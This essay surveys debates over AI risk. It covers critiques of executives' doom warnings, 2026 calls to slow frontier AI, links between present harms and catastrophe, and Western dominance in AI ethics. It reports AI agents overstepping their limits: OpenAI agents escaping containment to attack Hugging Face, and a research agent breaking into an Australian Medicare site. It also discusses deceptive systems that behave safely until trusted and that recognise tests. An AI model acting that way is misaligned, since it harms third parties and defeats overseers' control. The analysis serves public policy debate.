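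Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of superior beings filling the universe, and that they descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and led the British Eugenics Society. They also argue that eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability survive in the movement to build artificial general intelligence, and that companies use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held responsible for harm.

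The history is a good reason to ask whose idea of a better human being these movements have in mind, but it can't settle whether their claims about AI are true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists who developed much of modern statistics, and their methods still work. The bundle also includes people with opposite aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence and so gives readers little reason to invest in the companies trying to build it.

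Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify everything it will be asked to do. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it has to carry. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of general ones. Evaluators can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone to build a weapon, but passing those tests doesn't establish that it is safe in situations nobody thought of, and people who fear an AI takeover make much the same complaint.

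### Motives, effects and truth

The critique from power usually combines three claims. The first is that executives warn of superintelligence because they benefit from doing so. The second is that the warnings bring their companies money or influence, whatever the executives intend. The third is that the danger is unreal, or much smaller than the executives say.

None of these claims implies another. A burglar-alarm salesman gains if people believe his warnings about break-ins, but his commission doesn't change how many burglars there are. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) make the same point about AI in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published by the Indian news site Newslaundry. They note that people had split into those who think AI may kill everyone, those who think the bosses are fooling everyone, and those who don't know. They propose a fourth camp, which holds that the first two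 groups may both be right.

A speaker's interest affects how much a warning is worth as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious danger of takeover. Suppose also that company heads would have a 90 per cent chance of warning about it if the danger were real, and a 60 per cent chance if it weren't, because warnings help sell the product. Their warnings should then raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.63). If the chances were 80 and 20 per cent for scientists with no product to sell, their warnings should raise the estimate from 10 to about 31 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.26).

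The percentages are invented, but they illustrate the objection's limits. If executives would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. Proof that they were only selling something would therefore be a reason to ignore them and ask somebody else, but not to worry less about AI.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

The second half of 2026 is a good test of the critique, because the companies' leaders went beyond warning and asked for limits on their own work. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Simon Willison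 later counted 1,324. As TheZvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

They went to the government because of competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gains 4 and leaves its rival with nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gains 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and gain 1, although both would prefer 3.

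That summer a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models. Pachocki then wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

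A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

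In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from proposing voluntary steps to proposing laws. He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, one such limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. Governments would also be able to block training or release. Also on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

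### The critics' replies

Natasha Lennard argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms already known. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and some schools had banned AI from classrooms. But the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation explain the timing at least as well. Companies can still exploit an occasion they didn't create, so a better test of her claim is whether they use the warnings to resist action on data centres or schools.

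The science writer Philip Ball is more concerned with who counts as an expert. In his Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a worldwide panic. Journalists assumed that people who make the technology must know best, and the industry had encouraged that assumption for years. Ball thinks the industry has been so successful at this that its leaders now believe their own myth. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

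This is a fair criticism of the coverage. People who train a model learn how it behaves, but not how governments will react to it or how likely humanity is to die out. When the BBC asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton about another Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, he called it "not unreasonable". Ball reports that the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Samrat X and Sharma quote a more useful part of Hinton's answer, where he said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

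In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build a superintelligence, but he accepts that the companies mean what they say and thinks this makes them more dangerous. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. On his account, OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed their restrictions and ran them behind poor barriers to do well on a hacking test. He recommends that companies build useful products and take ordinary research precautions. Like Gebru and Torres, Newport blames a belief rather than greed, although he acknowledges that OpenAI's interest in selling shares may have added to the pressure.

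### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually describes an agency that has come to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Sacks meant that large companies can afford the proposed rules and startups can't, because the costs are fixed. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and half for one with $40 million.

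Whether that happens depends on which models the law covers. If it covers only the most capable ones, a startup that adapts a small model pays nothing to comply. But VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Covering those models too would close a safety gap, but Sacks's objection would then apply again.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and had said that product liability should discipline AI. Liability suits ordinary concerns well because someone whom a chatbot has harmed can sue, but it suits extinction badly because it works only after the harm, when no one would be left to sue. The competition that the July letter described would also make a voluntary slowdown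 harder. Sacks isn't disinterested either, since he made much of his career investing in startups, which he says the plan would hurt.

Critics further to the left share the suspicion but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject rules but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because competing firms that agree to delay new products usually want to avoid competition. Laboratories that slowed down together could spend less on training and charge for their existing models for longer. Companies trying to escape a price war face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies trying to escape a catastrophe, so we can't tell their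 motive from the request alone. It would help to know whether a public authority sets the limits and whether the companies can still undercut each other's prices.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants imposed on others. He also questions whether embedded evaluators would be independent. They would work beside employees whose starting salaries are around $400,000, according to advertisements Karpf has seen. If the evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the company will probably be paying them. Karpf compares them to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to expose fraud at their client Enron. Bank supervisors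 can do better because a government sends them and can impose heavy fines.

METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including that the company's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Karpf's objection is strongest against September's voluntary scheme. A law like the one Amodei outlined in November could give evaluators the public authority that Karpf finds missing, provided Congress, not Anthropic, writes the details.

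### Testing the critique

The following table lists observations that would support or weaken each part of the critique.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives warn because it pays | They stop when warnings become costly, or sign only statements that demand nothing | They accept losses, and employees say the same in private |
| The warnings give companies money or power | Governments adopt the companies' proposals, and rivals bear most of the cost | Governments restrict the companies or stop listening to them |
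| The danger is unreal or exaggerated | Independent researchers reject it, and careful precautions prevent incidents | Independent researchers share it, and incidents continue despite precautions |

The best evidence of company leaders' motives is what they have signed. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leaders of all the major AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which demanded no restrictions. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support that year's letter calling for a pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute circulated a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that it had more than 50,000 signatories. As of October 2025, no leader of an AI company had signed it. This is what one would expect if company leaders liked the prestige of giving a warning but did not want its consequences.

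The record for late 2026 is more mixed. Amodei asked for a law that could stop his own company from training a model, and Anthropic delayed the start of training its next one by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic privately believe their most powerful models can no longer be safely released, so the fear isn't just a public display. But six weeks is a modest sacrifice, and Amodei promised in September that developers could coordinate their pacing without losing their "commercial advantage". He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling shares in Anthropic. This record fits a sincere man who also wants his company to win much better than it fits a simple fraud.

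Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Sacks's suggestion is harder to believe, because a company preparing to sell shares would take a strange risk by arranging for an employee to accuse it of gambling with people's lives.

The critics have one strong piece of evidence about effects. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September, and by his own account the White House accord advocated similar steps 17 days later. Few campaigners against biased software have had results so quickly. The accord also left the companies to police themselves, which is close to the light regulation O'Sullivan expected. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, remarks that big business does not need to capture rules it created.

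But the companies' influence has limits. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability in the eyes of lawmakers and the White House. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during September's warnings, when successful hype should have raised them. Regulation can also hurt the companies that ask for it. Before the July letter, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another (Fortune, 2026). These cases show that a company asking for government control of dangerous models knows the government may use it. They don't show that warnings lead to restrictions, because officials acted on what the models could do.

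Neither the employees who signed the July letter nor Amodei uses the language of destiny that O'Sullivan criticises. The employees described the race as something governments and companies could control together, and Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on people's choices. But Amodei also argues that development can't stop because authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He treats the decision to build it as already made and leaves the public to decide how fast companies should build it.

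Whether the danger is real depends on evidence that doesn't come from company heads. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and he and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which no company leader would sign. O'Sullivan replies that universities also depend on industry money and that researchers build careers on the subject. So it is too strong to say that these scientists have "no stake", but a professor who calls for a ban isn't helping to sell the technology. Newport's confidence that the companies can't build superintelligence is also hard to maintain while their systems do a growing share of AI research, though nobody has shown that this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

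Newport and Amodei disagree most directly about the attack on Hugging Face, which had to deal with the break-in whichever of them is right. Newport blames a reckless experiment, while Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Recklessness explains how the agents got the chance to attack, but not why they chose targets unrelated to their task. Amodei says that similar, less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. Newport's explanation will look inadequate if such incidents continue under strict precautions, and Amodei's forecast will look inadequate if ordinary precautions stop them.

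## Are present harms and catastrophic risks separate problems?

The attack on Hugging Face harmed one company in the summer of 2026, and Amodei fears that it was also an early sign of something much worse. Researchers have usually divided concerns about AI between two communities, one working on "near-term" problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other on "long-term" problems such as superhuman AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that these concerns are connected. The policies and research directions chosen for today's systems could affect how people handle far more powerful ones. The near-term community could also use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency plans.

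### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The labels hide these connections because each one combines several properties. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four: how capable the AI has to be, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. All four are matters of degree, and existing definitions often switch between them. They quote one definition that classes an issue as near-term if society is grappling with it today, and as long-term if it arises only with far more advanced AI or becomes much more significant with it. Under that definition, cyberattacks would be both near-term and long-term, while the effects of today's software on inequality in fifty years would fit neither category.

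The table describes four problems in these terms.

| Problem | AI required | When the effects come | How certain | How extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's | Now | Already happening | Serious for each applicant |
| A takeover within three years | Far more capable | Soon, then permanently | Disputed | Affects everyone |
| Mass unemployment | More capable | Over years or decades | Disputed | Affects most workers |
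| Surveillance that keeps a government in power for generations | Today's | Over decades or longer | Uncertain | Affects a whole country or more |

Under Christiano's forecast, a takeover is "long-term" in every respect except when it would begin. The problem in the last row combines existing technology with very long-lasting effects, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect problems of this kind.

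Loose labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on its arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

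### How ordinary harms could add up to collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and argues that ordinary harms could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. She calls a risk "decisive" if an abrupt, large-scale event would cause extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover, as when a superintelligence turns the planet into paperclips. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

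The accumulative process has four steps. First, something goes wrong locally, such as a fault in one AI model. The effects then spread to whatever depends on the part that failed, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Feedback amplifies these effects, as when a government increases surveillance, its citizens resist, and it responds with more surveillance. Finally, the growing pressure pushes society past a threshold, and it changes abruptly.

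Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated images and messages have made rational public debate almost impossible, and democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information can't work together to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

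Harms that look minor one at a time could matter a great deal together. Five safeguards might keep a severe shock from becoming a collapse: reserve power, solvent banks, trusted news, working courts and cooperation between countries. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five fail in one shock out of 100,000. If ordinary harms from AI raise each chance to 30 per cent, all five fail in about one shock out of 400, which is 243 times as often. Returning just one safeguard to 10 per cent would then cut the danger by two-thirds. The percentages are invented, and real failures aren't independent, since a blackout also closes banks, so total failure is more likely than the multiplication suggests.

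Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, so it isn't obvious that this risk is existential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is at least as good an example of recovery, because the same connections that spread the virus also delivered vaccines. Her scenario also needs an unprecedented trigger, a blackout across three continents. She makes a good case that ordinary harms could make a disaster much worse, but a weaker case that humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh herself calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

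### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human control that requires neither a blackout nor a hostile machine. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers for over a century. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, workers will lose most of that income. Companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to do what its citizens want.

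Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people can grow richer while losing influence over the economy. Suppose people receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100. If total income grows tenfold while their share falls to 10 per cent, they receive 100. They are two-thirds richer but have little influence over what the economy produces, and prosperity could hide this loss for a long time. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

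People might notice that they are losing their position and use the state to protect it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't solve the problem, and the researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

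Job loss, an ordinary concern, is therefore a main cause of the catastrophe they fear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from automation to loss of control, and much of the remedy it proposes depends on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. So anyone worried about unemployment has reason to work on catastrophic risk as well.

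Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The objection is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. do mention resistance, though mainly to explain why it would fail. Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before anyone builds it, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

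History partly supports Jedlička. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so the resistance that corrected earlier technologies may weaken as AI replaces workers. That is a reason to protect people's bargaining power before they lose it.

### Existential hazards in the Global South

In the gradual scenarios, the existential danger still lies ahead. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, argue that AI already creates existential hazards for people in the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Richer countries use partly autonomous weapons there. Automation threatens jobs that Western companies moved abroad, such as call-centre work in the Philippines, and many of these countries can offer little support to people who lose them. Mining for AI hardware damages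 the land, and discarded electronics often end up in the same countries.

Singh and Vale claim that these dangers have "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that writers on superintelligence predict. They reason that whether a threat is existential depends as much on how vulnerable people are as on the threat itself. A shock that a rich country could absorb might destroy a community with no savings, insurance or functioning hospital.

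Their point about vulnerability is sound, but their evidence doesn't show that present harms are equal in magnitude to catastrophic ones. Much of their evidence on weapons concerns drone strikes from 2012 onwards, when human pilots usually controlled the drones remotely. On jobs, they cite press reports that the use of chatbots in call centres had risen from under 10 per cent before the pandemic to almost 25 per cent in 2021. Losing a call-centre job can ruin a family, but it doesn't threaten humanity's survival or permanently destroy its prospects, which is what "existential risk" normally means. If the term covers every threat to a community's survival, people will need another term for threats to everybody. Equal moral significance is easier to defend, at least for each victim, because someone killed by a drone loses as much as someone killed by a superintelligence.

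Singh and Vale have a better argument that keeps the usual meaning. Bostrom's own list of existential catastrophes includes "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches the height of its technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They propose that this should include a future in which humanity avoids hostile superintelligence, or even achieves a benevolent one, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery in the process. They are right if the misery is permanent. People can still end today's exploitation through laws, treaties and better wages, so it is not yet an existential catastrophe, but it could become part of one if powerful AI made it permanent.

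### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

Two events in 2026 are hard to assign to either community. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare site. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of some program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

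The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The direct harm was small, and a human hacker could have used the same flaw. But the agent had only been asked to do research, and it treated an access restriction as one more obstacle to finishing its task. People who fear an AI takeover have long predicted this behaviour. The incident doesn't show that the agent wanted power, and the missing safeguards fit Newport's view that the companies are reckless. Still, a more capable agent that behaved the same way could do far more damage on a power company's network.

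The breach also prompted the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it "obviously unacceptable". The breach gave the government another reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for companies and governments to disclose such incidents.

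### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not done so by late October.

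Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to American journalists. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises their account in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, an AI-enabled intelligence platform made by Palantir, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

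How much AI contributed is disputed. The newsletter writer Micah Erfan (2026) blames AI in the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but also lists old imagery and staffing cuts in the article. EconoTimes cites a report that Maven recommended the school as a target, and also reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Both could be true, and human approval is a weak safeguard if the approver assumes the software has already checked. But staff using the same outdated database without AI might have made the same mistake, so nobody outside the inquiry can say how much difference Maven made.

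If the officials are right, the strike resembles gradual disempowerment on a small scale, because some staff stopped making a judgement themselves even though nobody had decided that a machine should make it.

### Measures that serve both concerns

People can support the same rule without agreeing on which danger is worse. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a decision without sharing the principles behind it. Judges, for example, sometimes agree on a verdict for different reasons.

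Incident reporting could help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. OpenAI's security staff had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but the company didn't email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. A legal duty to report within three days would have brought the news 26 days earlier. The recipients would also have to act promptly. Staff took a day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. The AI Incident Database already lists the breach alongside everyday failures, including a consultancy's report to the Australian government that reportedly contained fabricated references. Researchers can use the same records to study unreliable chatbots and to look for early signs of a takeover.

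Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, and clear rules could settle in advance whether a supplier or its customer must check for outdated data. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, want public debate to focus on this kind of accountability instead of superintelligence, although they also take long-term risks seriously. But courts usually base damages on the harm done. The Medicare breach injured no patient, so a lawsuit would probably cost OpenAI little, however worrying the agent's behaviour was. Because liability is a poor response to near misses, regulators also need reports of them.

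Outside testers can examine the same model for discrimination and for a tendency to bypass access controls. They would have to start before the model is released, because the agent that entered the Medicare site was never a public product.

Other measures force a choice between protecting privacy and detecting attacks. OpenAI was able to discover the breach almost two months later only because it had kept records of what its agents did. Doing the same for customers' agents would mean storing people's medical questions, legal disputes and private plans, which thieves could steal and governments could demand. Deleting the records after a day would protect privacy but make a slow attack almost impossible to trace. A company could keep only a list of each agent's actions, but that list would often reveal what the customer wanted. People who worry mainly about surveillance can reasonably want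 a much shorter storage period than those who worry mainly about takeover.

The same conflict arises between governments. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. She thinks governments can combine the two, and they probably can, but central control would also give a few states or companies more of the power that people worried about surveillance and lock-in want to limit.

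### Dangers that no present harm would reveal

Reporting, lawsuits and repairs all come after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a decisive catastrophe. A system that followed Bostrom's treacherous turn would behave safely until it no longer needed people's trust. Complaints from rejected job applicants wouldn't lead anyone to work out how rival countries could verify each other's promises to stop training a dangerous model, how to test a system that recognises tests, or how to supervise work that is too fast and complex for people to follow. Very few of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted deal mainly with hostile or deceptive systems, so general work on AI safety doesn't automatically produce much research on them.

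Some ordinary concerns are also independent of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. Someone who defends fair hiring only as a protection against collapse would have to stop defending it if the link to collapse proved weak, even though biased hiring software would be just as unfair to applicants.

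## How far Western values dominate AI ethics

Biased hiring software wrongs applicants everywhere, but societies define fairness differently. In *Global AI Ethics*, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) drew on more than 800 works of social science and concluded that analysis of AI leaned towards American views and that little research had been done outside the United States and Western Europe. If that is still true, a few rich countries may have shaped the whole debate about which dangers of AI deserve attention, including extinction and bias.

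A debate can be narrow because its participants come from a few countries, because its concepts come from one tradition, or because it deals only with the problems of one kind of society. These don't always go together. A Kenyan philosopher can use an English utilitarian's theory to judge an American hiring tool, and an American anthropologist can study how a Saudi government app affects women.

### Who writes the guidelines

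The first large count, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), covered 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments, universities and campaign groups. American and British organisations had issued 34 of them. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) later covered 200 such documents from 37 countries.

| Where the issuer is based | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
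|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 (24%) | 58 (29%) |
| United Kingdom | 14 (17%) | 24 (12%) |
| Germany | 3 (4%) | 20 (10%) |
| Japan | 4 (5%) | 8 (4%) |
| China | 0 | 11 (5.5%) |
| India | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 (3.5%) |
| Africa | 0 | 1 (0.5%) |

North America and Western Europe issued 132 of the 200 documents (66 per cent), close to their share of the earlier list, which was about half as long.

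But these counts also depend on what the researchers could find and read. Corrêa and colleagues read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, but not Chinese, Hindi or Arabic. They point out that China published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019, against 74,000 from the United States, so 11 Chinese guidelines is probably an undercount. The earlier list had none, although a Chinese white paper on AI standards had discussed privacy in 2018. Africa's single document is misleading too, because 17 of the African Union's 55 members had privacy laws, which don't count as AI guidelines. Still, language explains only part of the gap. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), which compares principles issued at national level, puts China first in Asia but finds that most African countries had issued none.

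Few of these guidelines focus on superintelligence, despite Western dominance. Corrêa and colleagues judged that only 2 per cent were mainly about long-term problems such as superintelligent or misaligned AI. Another 47 per cent dealt with problems that existing systems cause, and 52 per cent combined the two, often by discussing job losses or autonomous weapons.

Research on what AI practitioners think is even more concentrated. Brown, Larasati and colleagues, in *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (2024), found 27 interview studies and similar work from the decade up to June 2023 in which people who build or research AI discussed its general effects. Eleven covered North America, Europe, Australia and Taiwan, two covered the Asia-Pacific region, and two had participants from several parts of the world. The other twelve gave no details of participants' backgrounds,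 though most took place in North America and Europe. A further search for studies from under-represented countries found only four.

Some of the barriers are practical. Hagerty and Rubinov report that African researchers often couldn't get visas for conferences in Europe and North America. The organisers of one leading conference therefore chose Addis Ababa for 2020, but it moved online because of the pandemic.

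### Whose concepts

Having more participants from a country doesn't necessarily bring more of its ideas into AI ethics. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examines Chinese academic papers on the ethics of AI, 110 of which refer to ethical guidelines. Only 28 of these cite guidelines from the Chinese government, while 43 cite the European Union's data protection law and 37 cite the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. Researchers may cite a rule without accepting it, and Chinese companies with European customers have to obey European law. Still, treating all these papers as evidence of a distinctively Chinese ethics would be a mistake, because many of them refer to European law or Asimov's fiction.

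Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, finds a narrower set of ideas in the technology itself. Developers often assume that people's values are preferences, which a machine can infer from behaviour, measure and maximise. Her counterexample is the Balinese cockfight, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A man may bet a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is clearly going to lose, because he wants to stand by his allies and save face. A system that learned his values from his bets would infer that he loved gambling and was bad at it, and might offer him more chances to gamble.

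This is a good objection to inferring values from behaviour, but it isn't specific to Western values. Parents in Ohio buy overpriced raffle tickets to support their child's school, not to win the hamper. Many Western philosophers also deny that a good life consists in satisfying as many preferences as possible. The assumption belongs to one strand of economics and computer science rather than to Western thought as a whole.

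Like Bender and Hanna, Schmer-Galunder observes that boosters and doomers both treat powerful AI as inevitable. She traces this belief to an "origin story" shaped largely by English-language science fiction. That origin may explain why the belief appeals to people in California, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

Language models could spread Western assumptions even to people who never read AI ethics guidelines. Schmer-Galunder cites recent evidence that models lean towards Western values and represent other populations inaccurately, and notes that English dominates their training data. One test is to give a model questions from an international opinion survey and compare its answers with those from each country. The results are only a rough guide to how the model treats its users, because a model that gives typically American answers could still give a Nigerian sound advice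 about a family quarrel. A model that matches the average Nigerian answer could also offend the many Nigerians who disagree with that answer.

### Whose problems

Hagerty and Rubinov cite a 2018 estimate that an American household can produce a piece of digital data every six seconds. In Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, the average household produced none. Developers who train a system on such data learn very little about Mozambicans, and an auditor who checks the system against the same data won't notice that they are missing.

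People also disagree about what counts as an effect of AI. Brown and colleagues found that practitioners in rich countries differed in how much they cared about wider social effects, and that many focused on the quality of their tools or on obeying the law. Practitioners in poorer countries were more likely to mention the conduct of global corporations, the influence of wealthy governments and donors, and the exclusion of affected communities. A standard bias audit, which can show whether medical software works as well for women as for men, can't show whether a country should depend on a foreign company for that software.

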